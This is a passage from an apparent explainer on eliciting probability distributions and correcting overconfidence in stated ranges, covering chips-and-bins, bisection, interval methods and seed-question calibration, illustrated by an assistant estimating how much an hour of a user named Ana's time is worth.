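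### Fixing the values or fixing the probabilities

Any spread corresponds to a curve that gives, for each dollar figure, the probability that the true value is below it. An elicitor can find points on this curve by choosing dollar figures and asking for probabilities, or by choosing probabilities and asking for dollar figures.

With a fixed-interval method, the elicitor chooses ranges of values and the person says how probable each one is. The person can give percentages or use the roulette method, which means spreading a set number of chips over bins. The share of chips in a bin is its probability. Roulette is a fixed-interval method because the elicitor chooses the ranges, though people sometimes contrast the two. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) classifies it this way under the name "chips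 and bins". Other researchers call it the histogram method, and a common computer version is the Distribution Builder. Decision Science News' *A JavaScript library for adding distribution builders to your experiments* traces the idea to Kabus, who used poker chips in 1976.

With a quantile method, the elicitor fixes the probabilities and the person names the matching values. To give the median, for example, the person names the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. In bisection, one such method, the person names the median and then splits the range on each side of it into two equally likely parts to get the quartiles.

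| Method | What the assistant sets | What Ana supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fixed intervals | Dollar ranges | A percentage for each range | 40% for $20 to $30 |
| Roulette | Dollar ranges and a number of chips | Chips for each range | 8 of 20 chips on $20 to $30 |
| Bisection | Probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% | A dollar figure for each probability | $25 for 50% |

### Ana's twenty chips

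The assistant begins by asking which figures Ana would consider very unlikely. *Design of the experiments*, the protocol for the studies by Bojke and colleagues, does this with two blanks, one for a low figure and one for a high figure, so that no number on the screen suggests an answer. Ana writes that less than $10 or more than $50 is very unlikely. The assistant draws six bins, each $10 wide, from $0 to $60. This leaves some room beyond both of her limits. It then gives her 20 chips, each worth 5%, and she places them like this:

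| Value of an hour | $0–10 | $10–20 | $20–30 | $30–40 | $40–50 | $50–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 5% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

To find the mean, the assistant treats each chip as if it were in the middle of its bin:

mean = (1×5 + 5×15 + 8×25 + 4×35 + 2×45) / 20 = $25.50

The median is the point with ten chips on each side. Six chips are below $20, so the assistant needs four of the eight in the next bin. If the chips are spread evenly within each bin, the median is halfway through that bin, at $25. The lower quartile has five chips below it. One is in the first bin and the other four are among the five in the second, so the quartile is four-fifths of the way through the second bin, at $18. The upper quartile has fifteen chips below it, including one of the four in the fourth bin, so it is a quarter of the way through that bin,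 at $32.50.

With plain fixed intervals, the assistant could ask, "How likely is it that the figure is below $10? Below $20?" and so on up to $50. To describe the same spread, Ana would answer 5%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%.

With bisection, it would ask three questions:

1. "What figure is the true one equally likely to be above or below?" Ana says $25.
2. "Suppose you learned that it was below $25. What figure would now split the possibilities into two equally likely halves?" She says $18.
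3. "Suppose you learned that it was above $25 instead. What figure would split those possibilities?" She says $32.50.

In the next step of the protocol, the program tells people what their answers imply and invites them to revise. Ana would read that her answers imply the figure is as likely to be between $18 and $32.50 as outside that range, which she might not have noticed while answering the questions one at a time.

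The assistant can now work out whether to ask Ana more before deciding on a $28 courier. The mean estimate for the value of her hour is $25.50, so the assistant would not hire the courier based on what it knows now. But there is a 38% chance that her hour is worth more than $28. Averaged over the whole spread of values, learning the exact figure first would be worth $3.18, which justifies a short question if further thought would produce an exact figure.

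The three methods can describe the same spread, but they allow different mistakes. Someone who answers the plain questions might say that the figure is 30% likely to be below $20 and only 25% likely to be below $30, which is impossible. Chips rule this out, but they can't express probabilities smaller than one chip. Ana may have left the top bin empty because she thought it had a 2% chance. If the assistant records that bin as zero, no later answer can raise it, because updating multiplies the existing probability. The assistant should give empty bins a small probability, or fit a smooth curve with tails that extend beyond the chips.

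The assistant learns little about the extremes from bisection. The chips give a 10% chance that Ana's hour is worth more than $40, but her quartiles show only a 25% chance that it is worth more than $32.50. If the assistant spreads that 25% evenly between $32.50 and her limit of $50, it gets about a 14% chance of a value above $40.

Dstl advises against asking people directly for the extremes or for a standard deviation. Its guide reviews experiments in which people saw a sample and then estimated facts about it. In one, an audience briefly saw grids of red and blue squares. In that experiment and similar ones, the average estimate was usually within 5% of the true proportion. People also judged medians well, but they were poor at judging variance and the tails of a distribution. When a sample was lopsided, their estimates of the mean were pulled towards the median.

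The assistant should not ask for the most likely value in place of the median, though the same guide suggests this to keep the question simple. The two are about the same when the spread is symmetrical, but if Ana thinks the most likely figure is $15 and the true one could easily be $30 or $50, her median is well above $15.

Dstl also suggests describing the quartile questions as bets. An expert with £10 to stake moves a divider until she would be equally happy to bet on either side of it. This works for a bet on how long a queue will take, because someone can time the queue, but a bet on what Ana's hour is worth has no result unless she and the assistant agree on what would settle it, such as the figure she gives tomorrow evening.

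### How the bins steer the answer

Both fixed-interval methods require the elicitor to show the person some numbers. Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck (2006), in *Trial Roulette*, tested how much the layout of the bins affects people's answers. Across three studies, 121 people produced more than 700 distributions by placing chips in bins. The researchers showed the same range of values sometimes as one bin and sometimes as two or three. In 77% of 52 comparisons between groups, the group that saw the range divided gave it more probability. In 4%, that group gave it less.

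Other details mattered less. People gave similar answers with 20 chips and with 33, and drawing the bins' widths in proportion to the ranges they covered made no consistent difference. The answers were also very repeatable, with a typical correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of chips when people assessed the same quantity twice. But bins that steered people the same way both times would also produce a high correlation.

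Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suggest a reason why people give a range more probability when it is split into more bins. They may feel they ought to put something in most of the bins, including those they think are impossible. Suppose Ana places 16 of her 20 chips according to what she believes and spreads the other four evenly over all the bins. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her hour is worth more than $40, and two of the six bins are above $40, about 15% of her chips will end up there. If the assistant divides those two bins into four, the share will rise to 18%, although her belief is the same.

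The range of the bins can matter as well. If the bins run to $200, Ana could infer that some people value an hour that highly, much as people inferred from the answer scale how much television was normal. So the assistant should use bins of equal width and a range based on Ana's own limits.

Chips also seem to have an advantage over stated percentages. *Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared the two in ten studies with 14,553 participants. Some people used a Distribution Builder, and others set a slider for each bin to show how probable it was. An early poster on this work, *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (2020), describes tasks in which people typically saw a set of numbers, such as the fuel economy of 50 cars, and then tried to reproduce its distribution.

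The Distribution Builder was usually more accurate, but the gap was small. The supplement to *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions* measures error as the largest difference between a person's cumulative curve and the true one. For symmetrical distributions in the first study, this error averaged 15 percentage points with chips and 18 with sliders. The chips' advantage also held when Hu and Simmons compared the answers with what participants themselves believed. That comparison is more relevant to Ana, who has no true distribution to match.

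The exception was right-skewed distributions, in which most values are low and a few are much higher. Results for these were mixed, and sliders sometimes did better. Slider users more often started with the lowest bin and put too much probability there, which does less harm when low values really are common. When some people in the last study used the sliders in reverse order, the sliders' disadvantage shifted from distributions with a long tail of low values to right-skewed ones. The assistant shouldn't choose sliders just because Ana's trade-off rate could well be right-skewed, with an hour occasionally worth a great deal to her. It would be relying on one error to cancel another before it knew the shape of her answer.

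### Do fixed values work better than fixed probabilities?

The larger choice is between asking for probabilities and asking for values. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), Abbas, Budescu and colleagues found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the values and asking for probabilities. People's answers were more accurate and contradicted one another less often. Most participants preferred this method, and it was a little faster. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014), Goldstein and Rothschild likewise found that a graphical method with bins was more accurate than standard questions on ten measures.

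*Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016) found a weaker effect. 110 students in Turin answered factual questions, such as the area of Italy. Everyone first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible. One group then gave values for set probabilities, while the other gave probabilities for set values within their own range. The truth fell outside the students' 90% ranges about 50% of the time, instead of 10%. The group that gave probabilities did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.07).

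Ferretti and colleagues think the students' own limits caused the problem. Because those limits were already too narrow, dividing up the space between them could not help much. They suggest that the elicitor set the limits instead, but recognise that people may treat those limits as anchors or as information. Ana's assistant compromises by extending the bins beyond her limits, which balances the risk of too narrow a range against the risk of influencing her answer.

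One result favoured fixed probabilities. The researchers asked the students which side of their median they would rather bet on. Someone who has given a true median should have no preference. Students who had named a median directly preferred one side 42% of the time, against 55% when the researchers had calculated it from stated probabilities. So if the assistant mainly needs a central figure, it may be better to ask Ana for one than to derive it from her chips. Ferretti and colleagues also discarded 59 of 990 answers because the cumulative probabilities went down where they should have gone up, a kind of contradiction that chips prevent.

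Surveys of AI researchers show that this choice can affect a forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used both formats. Fixed-probability questions asked, for example, for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of having happened. Fixed-years questions asked for the chance that it would happen within a given time, such as 25 years. Someone who gives 2050 as the year for a 50% chance should also say 50% when asked about 2050. But the format affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey, as it had in the pilot studies.

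*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found a similar effect, but its cause and which format was more accurate remained open questions. Researchers still use both formats. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, gave some people fixed dates and others fixed probabilities.

The assistant can run the same check on Ana. Her chips put a 30% chance on an hour being worth more than $30. A few days later, it could ask her what dollar figure she thinks the value of an hour has a 30% chance of exceeding. If she says $45, at least one of her answers depends on the format. Averaging them would hide the conflict, just as averaging a price and a choice would.

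### A simulated clinic with a known answer

Factual questions are a limited test of whether a range is the right width. If someone's range for the area of Italy misses the true figure, she may have expressed a mistaken belief accurately or a sound belief badly. A researcher can count how many ranges miss, but can't say how wide any one of them should have been. Bojke and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling all the information people based their answers on.

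The researchers recruited 72 students with a background in health to run an imaginary clinic. On each simulated day, a student chose one of two pills for between 6 and 13 patients and saw how many lost their symptoms. Afterwards, the student gave a spread for the share of all patients the better pill would relieve. Because the program recorded every result, the researchers could use Bayesian updating to calculate the spread the evidence supported. They paid students partly for accuracy, £30.60 on average.

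Each student did this four times, twice with chips and twice with bisection. Each method had one round with plentiful evidence (25 days of results for the better pill) and one with sparse evidence (10 days). In the sparse rounds, the pill's success rate also changed from day to day, which made the evidence even less reliable.

Neither method pushed the centre of the spread up or down. Across all 288 answers, the mean was only about one percentage point away from the correct one on average, although individual answers varied widely in both directions. The widths were much worse. Bojke and colleagues measured them with

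log ratio = ln(standard deviation of the answer / correct standard deviation)

A perfect answer scores zero, a spread that is too wide scores above zero, and one that is too narrow scores below it. Students were underconfident when they had plentiful evidence. Their average score was 1.35, so a typical spread was about 3.9 times too wide. They were overconfident when evidence was sparse, with an average of −0.71, which means a typical spread was about half as wide as it should have been.

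A rough calculation shows the size of the first error. In 25 days a student saw about 240 patients. If the pill worked for 40% of them, the correct standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, but a typical student's answer had a standard deviation of about 12. Students may have been partly reporting how much the results varied from day to day, not just their uncertainty about the overall rate, but the experiment didn't test this. It also can't show whether fewer days or the changing success rate caused the overconfidence in the sparse rounds, because those rounds differed in both ways.

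Bisection and chips gave similar spreads when evidence was sparse. When evidence was plentiful, bisection gave wider spreads than chips, and the extra width was an error. Health economists generally expect bisection to give wider spreads, and some argue that this makes it a better way to represent uncertainty. The overall distance between each answer and the correct distribution varied too much to show which method was more accurate.

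About 43% of students called chips easy to use, compared with 24% for bisection, and 65% said they would choose chips another time, compared with 32%. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, asked cancer and urology specialists about a rare complication of prostate cancer treatment, using chips and a second method. In the second, each specialist gave a lowest, highest and most likely value, a spreadsheet divided the range into four intervals, and the specialist gave a probability for each. This is still a fixed-interval method, but the intervals are based on the expert's own values.

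Of the seven specialists interviewed, five preferred the second method. Those who finished rated chips as slightly easier but thought the second method reflected their beliefs slightly better, and one said it made them think more. Another gave up on the chips, saying, "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" The combined spread from the chips was slightly narrower, with a mean of 10% compared with 14%. Seven people are too few to settle which method is better, especially when 27 were invited.

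That difference did not affect the decision. The treatment cost more than £160,000 for each year of healthy life it added, whichever spread the researchers used, and the British health service usually pays no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for that.

### New situations and other people's answers

In the clinic, students answered about the same sort of patients they had seen. People often have to answer about something slightly different, which Bojke and colleagues tested in a second experiment. Patients now belonged to two groups, and the pill worked for 35% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller. Students saw the groups in a ratio of 80 to 20, 70 to 30 or 60 to 40. They then gave one spread for a population with the same mix and another for a population split evenly.

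For a student who had seen the 80 to 20 mix, the correct centre moves from 41% to 50%. Students' answers were not detectably less accurate when they had to make this adjustment, or when it was larger. But each student made it only once, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The students had also seen everything they needed for the calculation. Ana would have a harder task if her assistant asked what an hour will be worth to her after she changes jobs.

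A third experiment examined how people respond to seeing other answers. Their response matters for the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. If the least accurate people revise most, the group should improve with each round.

Bojke and colleagues showed each student an invented group summary. When the summary agreed with the student's own spread, 20% of students revised their answers. This rose to 54% when the summary disagreed but showed no more certainty than the student, and to 61% when it disagreed and showed more certainty. Delphi groups are supposed to improve because less accurate members revise more, but the less accurate students were no more likely to revise than the accurate ones. The invented summaries were also always closer to the truth than the student was. A real group's summary might not be,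 and the same willingness to revise could then lead people away from the truth.

In a variation, students saw three separate answers instead of a summary. When the three answers broadly agreed with one another, 53% of students revised their own, compared with 24% when the answers conflicted.

Here too, the format affected how often students revised their answers. In the first version, 57% of students using chips changed their spread, but only 32% of those using bisection did. When students saw three conflicting answers, half the chip users revised and none of the bisection users did. People may hold an answer less firmly when they give it in chips, or it may only be that moving a chip takes less effort than working out three quartiles again.

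It is reasonable to move towards people who seem to know more when the question is about a pill. It is much less clear why Ana should move towards her neighbours' spreads for the value of an hour, since they have not been observing the same thing. An assistant that shows her other users' chips may therefore make her answer more conventional without making it more accurate. To learn what she thinks, it should hide them until she has finished.

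### Asking for spreads over values

All of these studies asked about facts, forecasts or numbers that people had seen. None asked people for a spread over their own trade-off rates and then checked it against what they concluded on reflection or chose later. The findings that chips are easy to use and that extra bins attract probability probably still apply to Ana, because both are about how people handle the format. The evidence on accuracy is harder to apply to her, because a method that helps people report what they know may not help them work out what they want.

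Filling in the bins might also change the value it is supposed to measure. If Ana has never considered what an hour is worth, putting eight chips on $20 to $30 could lead her to settle on that range. Even when the questions were factual, Hu and Simmons found that constructing a distribution usually made people more confident in their best guess.

To test both possibilities, a developer could ask one group of users for a spread in chips, a second for quartiles and a third for neither, then ask everyone the next evening what figure they had reached after thinking it over. If the spreads were well judged, about half of the figures in the first two groups would fall between the user's own lower and upper quartiles. If those two groups' figures were more tightly clustered than the third group's, or had a different average, the spread question had probably influenced them.

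Until someone runs such a test, chips are a reasonable default for Ana. They rule out contradictory probabilities, most of the students liked them, and they did slightly better than stated percentages in most comparisons. When the assistant needs only a central figure and a rough range, bisection has the advantage of showing her fewer numbers.

Chips may work particularly well for asking how much a person's valuation varies from case to case. If Ana's figure changes from day to day, the assistant can let each chip stand for an errand and ask, "Think of your last twenty errands. On how many was an hour worth $20 to $30 to you?" This is close to what people did in the experiments with cars, where they described the spread of cases they had already seen. The assistant should ask separately what figure she would settle on after an evening's thought, because many varied errands could leave her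 with a wide spread for the first question and a narrow one for the second. If Ana places her chips identically both times, the assistant should check whether she understood them as the same question.

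## Reading a stated range: overconfidence and its correction

Suppose Ana is 80% sure that a courier will charge between $15 and $35 for an errand. She is overconfident if her 80% ranges contain the price the courier quotes less than 80% of the time, for example only half the time. Moore and Healy call this overprecision, to distinguish it from other kinds of overconfidence, such as thinking oneself better than other people. Overprecision matters to the assistant because a range that is too narrow makes a further question look less useful than it is.

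### How often ranges miss

When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the correct answer, it does so less than half the time, according to *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008). In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. People's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how much they knew.

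Expertise doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence much. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, questioned IT professionals and students at a Californian university about both the IT industry and the university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate (the share of ranges that contain the truth), but they were also narrower, which lowered it. So Ana's experience with couriers should improve her best guess, but the assistant can't assume it makes her ranges more reliable.

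The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an online essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, reports that people rating their confidence in answers tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, but that their ranges are almost never too wide. This suggests that part of the problem lies in producing a range. *Wide of the Mark* examined beliefs about chance events with known probabilities and found that people spread their probabilities too widely. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat overconfidence as a fixed trait that affects all of Ana's answers equally.

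### Why people give narrow ranges

One explanation is that people consider too few possibilities. Bojke and colleagues describe a clinician who remembers a few striking successes or failures of a treatment and neglects the rest. Ana might think of her last two couriers and forget what one charged her the week before Christmas.

Another explanation is that people start from a best guess and adjust outwards too little, as they do with an anchor. If this is right, people who state their best guess first should give narrower ranges. The evidence is mixed. Soll and Klayman found that hit rates were the same whether people gave the middle value first, last or in between. An earlier experiment by Block and Harper found that writing down a best guess first made people less overconfident.

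A third explanation is that people prefer to be informative. "Between $1 and $500" almost certainly contains the courier's price, but it would be a useless answer to a friend. Yaniv and Foster proposed in the 1990s that people accept a higher risk of being wrong in order to say something useful. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* suggests that this habit is largely unconscious, and that people may not find it worth overriding for the small rewards experimenters offer. On this view, a narrow range reflects how Ana thinks conversation works more than what she believes. The assistant could tell her that a wide range is helpful because it will use the range to decide whether to check with her again.

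Soll and Klayman point out that some overconfidence can also come from random variation in the width of people's ranges, even if the average width is right. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and a range of the right width would contain the truth 80% of the time. If Ana makes half her ranges 50% too wide and half 50% too narrow, the wide ones will contain the truth about 94% of the time and the narrow ones about 48%. Her average falls to 71% because the narrow ranges lose more hits than the wide ones gain. Soll and Klayman nevertheless concluded that the main cause of overconfidence was that people's ranges were too narrow overall.

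### Asking for each end separately

The simplest remedy is to split the question in two. In Soll and Klayman's research, one group gave a single range they were 80% sure contained the answer. Another group gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, one they were 90% sure was too high. Both are 80% ranges, because the second method leaves a 10% chance at each end. In the comparison Mandelkern and his co-author report, 39% of the single-question ranges contained the truth, compared with 57% of the two-question ranges.

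The usual explanation is that each question prompts a new search of memory. Ana looks for reasons the courier might be cheap, then for reasons it might be expensive. In an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen, some people gave only a lower limit and others only an upper one. Combining the two groups' limits produced wider ranges than people gave when they supplied both.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) went further and let people choose their own level of confidence. Their four-step procedure asks for

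1. the lowest realistic value,
2. the highest realistic value,
3. a best guess,
4. how confident the person is that the truth lies between the first two.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step version in three studies with a total of 79 experts, who predicted infection rates or the size of marine invertebrate populations. Across the studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of about 12 percentage points. The researchers call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but the earlier studies used different people and questions. The four-step version also did better in a direct comparison with a three-step one, though with so few experts the benefit could have been anywhere from negligible to very large.

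Because people choose different levels of confidence, the elicitor has to convert their ranges before comparing them. A common formula stretches each side in proportion:

new low = best − (best − low) × 80 / confidence

new high = best + (high − best) × 80 / confidence

If Ana's best guess is $25 and she is 60% sure of $15 to $35, the formula gives an 80% range of about $12 to $38. This is too narrow if her beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The middle 80% of a normal distribution is 1.52 times as wide as the middle 60%, but the formula widens her range only 1.33 times. The 80% range should be about $10 to $40. The assistant would do better to use the normal distribution when her stated confidence is far from 80%.

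### Does building a range first improve the best guess?

Several procedures for eliciting expert judgments ask for the limits before the best guess, in the hope that considering extreme cases will make the guess more accurate. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments that tested this, with answers from 550 people analysed. Each person answered 18 questions, giving each answer as a percentage. Some questions were general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Others were about fellow participants, such as the share who had petted a cat in the past three days, so nobody could look up the answers. Half the people gave their best guess first, and half gave it after the range and a confidence rating.

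The guesses were off by about 20 percentage points on average in both groups. The researchers compared the groups on three types of question in each experiment, and only one of the nine differences was statistically significant. They are therefore sceptical that building a range first helps.

Their averages are still consistent with a small benefit. In all nine comparisons, people who built the range first had the smaller average error, and the overall difference was 1.5 to 1.9 points in each experiment. The comparisons within an experiment involve the same people, so the nine aren't independent, but the pattern would be surprising if order made no difference. Each test may have been too small to detect an effect of this size.

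The order had no detectable effect on the ranges, which also counts against the idea that people produce narrow ranges by anchoring on a best guess they have just stated. After conversion to 80%, the ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments. The researchers discarded many answers, often because the best guess lay outside the person's own range, so the results describe people who followed the procedure. Ana's assistant can reasonably ask for the low and high figures first, since this takes no extra effort, but the best guess probably won't be much better.

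### Judging every interval in turn

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) proposed replacing the request for a range with a fixed-interval question that covers every possible value. The researcher then calculates a 90% range from the answers. In his dissertation, Haran reports that the method reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. The explanation is again that people have to consider values they would not otherwise have thought of.

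The wider ranges might only reflect the pressure to put something in every bin, so Hu and Simmons used the same measure of confidence for everyone. In ten studies, people made a prediction, and some then judged every interval. All of them rated how likely their prediction was to be right, or close to right, and in one study they could also bet on it.

The calculated ranges were wider in most of the studies that compared them, as Haran and his colleagues had found. Yet judging every interval usually left people more confident in their predictions. In one study, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions were within five points 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at about 60%. Judging every interval raised that estimate by about four percentage points compared with only making a prediction.

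The study with bets also raises doubts about range width as a measure of confidence. The width of a fan's range was almost unrelated to whether they would bet on their prediction, with correlations of −0.05 for ranges they stated directly and −0.11 for ranges calculated from their intervals. Their confidence ratings were more strongly correlated with betting, at 0.28. An assistant that wants to know how far it can rely on Ana's $25 should therefore ask her both for a range and for how likely the price is to be within $5 of that figure.

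### More-or-less comparisons

Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, have people compare numbers instead of stating a range. Their program starts with a range wide enough to contain any reasonable answer and draws two numbers from it at random. The person says which is closer to the truth and how sure they are. The program repeats this ten times.

Suppose Ana's assistant starts with a range of $0 to $100 for the courier's price and asks whether $20 or $80 is closer. She is certain that $20 is closer, so the assistant removes everything above $50, the midpoint. It then offers $15 and $45, and she is 70% sure that $15 is closer. Since she isn't certain, it removes nothing, but it records a provisional best guess 70% of the way from $45 to $15, which is $24. At the end it averages these guesses. Ana's range is whatever she has not ruled out, so it is wider if she is reluctant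 to exclude values.

In the first experiment, 31 students estimated the number of circles on a screen. The true number fell within the ranges they stated directly less than 30% of the time, and within the ranges from the comparisons about 85% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because there were always between 100 and 300 circles and the ranges from the comparisons were 264 wide on average. A fixed answer of "68 to 332", which is equally wide, would have contained the true number every time.

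The best guesses are better evidence that the method helps people use what they know. Those from the comparisons correlated at 0.64 with the true numbers, while those from direct questions had almost no correlation. But Welsh and Begg acknowledge that a correlation near zero suggests the students found the direct task extremely hard or weren't trying. In a follow-up, people gave ranges for the same picture ten times, mixed in with 30 others to hide the repeats. The combined ranges contained the truth 89% of the time, compared with 91% for the more-or-less method, and the best guesses were nearly as accurate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking repeatedly, although the comparisons took three minutes instead of seventeen.

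Other experiments used more ordinary questions. On 15 trivia questions, the method's ranges contained the truth 72% of the time, compared with 37% and 39% for two direct methods. People rated their confidence in these ranges at 86%, so they were still overconfident by 14 points, about half as much as with direct questions. Their best guesses were typically off by about the same amount with all three methods. In *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation* (Welsh and Begg, 2015), 158 oil-industry employees forecast prices and weather one and four weeks ahead, giving ranges they were supposed to be certain of. Direct ranges missed the true value just over 25% of the time, and ranges from the comparisons missed it about 7% of the time.

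The starting range is the method's weak point. In the forecasting study, the American version of a question about the silver price started with too narrow a range, so some people could not have captured the true price whatever they chose. The researchers dropped that question from the American results and widened the range for later British participants. For a courier's price, the assistant can set the starting range from past quotes. For the value of Ana's hour, it would have to choose the limits itself, and she might take them as a hint about what is normal. Welsh and Begg found no sign that the first pair of numbers pulled people's final guesses towards those numbers, but the starting range as a whole could still have influenced the guesses.

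### Warnings, training and feedback

Bojke and colleagues reviewed the research on reducing bias in expert judgement and found that simply telling people their ranges are usually too narrow does little. Longer training works better if it explains why the bias occurs and gives people a way to counter it. Such training reduced overconfidence among petroleum engineering students, though it didn't reduce anchoring.

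The review found the most consistent support for ways of asking that make people consider more possibilities. It advises never collecting a range in a single step. The elicitor should ask for the two ends separately, or for judgements of several smaller intervals, and then let people check and change their answers. Later studies by Hu and Simmons make the support for judging intervals look weaker.

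Researchers also disagree about how much some other techniques help. Ferretti and colleagues asked people to think of reasons their highest and lowest estimates might be wrong, and to consider hypothetical bets on their ranges. Bojke and colleagues count the results as reductions in overconfidence, while Welsh and Begg describe the effect on the width of the ranges as small.

Extensive evidence supports repeated feedback as a way to correct overconfidence. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, tend to be well calibrated about the weather, though not necessarily about other subjects. Ana's assistant could give her similar practice by asking her for a range before each courier quotes a price, then showing her how the quote compared.

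### Correcting ranges with seed questions

Even careful questioning leaves some overconfidence, so elicitors also measure and correct for it with seed questions, whose answers they can check. The best-known procedure is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed to combine the judgements of several experts. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

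For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, the median, and one that it has a 95% chance of being below. These divide the possible answers into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst counts where the answers to the seed questions fell and calculates

D = 2M × Σ s ln(s / p)

Here M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each part, p is the share that should have, and Σ means summing over the four parts. D is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a D at least this large by chance.

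Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. If 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four parts, the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six answers are outside the expert's 90% ranges, the score is about 0.002. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts from real applications before 2006 scored below 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting the idea that someone is well calibrated. Scores based on so few seed questions are rough, so they warn against reading much into small differences between experts.

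Cooke's model combines this score with a measure of how informative each expert's ranges are, and weights the expert by the result. The overconfident expert gets less weight, but the model doesn't widen that expert's ranges. It therefore can't help the assistant with Ana's ranges, because the assistant is asking only her.

The assistant can use seed questions in a simpler way, by measuring how often her ranges are right and widening them to match. Suppose it has recorded her 80% ranges for many couriers' prices, and only half contained the price. If her errors follow a normal distribution, the middle 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, and the middle 50% extends 0.67. Ana's ranges have been reaching only 0.67 standard deviations, so the assistant multiplies their width by

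1.28 / 0.67 ≈ 1.9

Her range of $15 to $35 extends $10 either side of $25. The corrected one extends $19 either side, from about $6 to $44.

This assumes that her ranges are centred in the right place. If the prices she misses are nearly always above her range, the assistant should move the range up before deciding how much to widen it. It also assumes a symmetrical curve, which fits prices poorly because they can't fall below zero. Stretching the range proportionally instead, so that a doubling and a halving count as equally large errors, gives about $10 to $51.

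Estimating the factor also takes a lot of data. If 10 of 20 ranges contained the price, Ana's long-run hit rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, so the right factor could be from 1.2 to 3.3. If 50 of 100 ranges contained it, the factor would be between about 1.5 and 2.4. The assistant should not apply a factor estimated from 80% ranges to ranges at other confidence levels. In a study by Budescu and Du that Mandel and colleagues cite, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right, and 50% ranges were too wide.

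### When the range is about a value

Now suppose Ana's 80% range for what an hour of her time is worth to her is $15 to $35. Widening it by the same factor of 1.9 would give $6 to $44, but that factor came from couriers' prices, and the assistant has no hit rate for the value of her hour.

Widening a range that was already right makes the assistant overestimate the value of asking. Suppose a courier would save Ana an hour for $28, and her belief about the value of the hour follows a normal distribution centred on $25. Learning the exact figure first would be worth about $1.84 with her original range, but about $4.54 with the wider one. An assistant using the wider range will therefore interrupt her with questions that aren't worth her time.

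There are good reasons to doubt that the factor carries over. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that someone who does well on one kind of judgement will do well on another. They recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same form as the questions that matter, and on the same subject if possible. Calibration learned from feedback is also specific to its subject, as the weather forecasters show. Ana's errors about couriers probably come from forgotten or missing facts, while her range for the hour may reflect changes from day to day or the lack of any precise value. People can also be underconfident, as the students in the simulated clinic were when they had plenty of evidence, so the right correction might be to narrow the range.

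The closest evidence comes from Hu and Simmons, who in several studies asked people to predict other participants' preferences, such as how many preferred Thanksgiving to Christmas. People were overconfident in these predictions too. So the bias extends to questions about preferences when the answers can be checked, but predicting a survey result is different from working out what one wants.

The assistant could score Ana's ranges against something else it can observe, such as her later choices. It could ask, "If couriers quote you $25 for each of your next ten one-hour errands, how many times will you accept?" and get an 80% range for the number. If she says six to eight and accepts four times, the range has missed. This measures how well she predicts her own behaviour, including what she does when she is tired or in a hurry. The result is useful for anticipating her choices but less useful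 for learning what she would endorse, because a choice she regrets counts the same as one she stands by.

The assistant could also ask Ana the same question again and see whether her new answer falls inside the old range. This measures how steady her answers are, but it can't detect a constant bias, and she may score well just by remembering what she said. Averaging repeated estimates of a fact tends to bring them closer to the truth, but averaging Ana's answers about her hour only gives the assistant a better estimate of her usual answer, which may not be the one she would defend.

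Repeated answers can also make someone look overconfident when she isn't. Suppose Ana's answers vary around $25, with 80% of them between $15 and $35, and she knows exactly how much they vary. Each time, she gives a range of $10 either side of that day's answer. Her next answer will fall inside that range only about 64% of the time, because both answers vary. The assistant should therefore compare new answers with a range around her usual figure, or allow for the variation in both answers.

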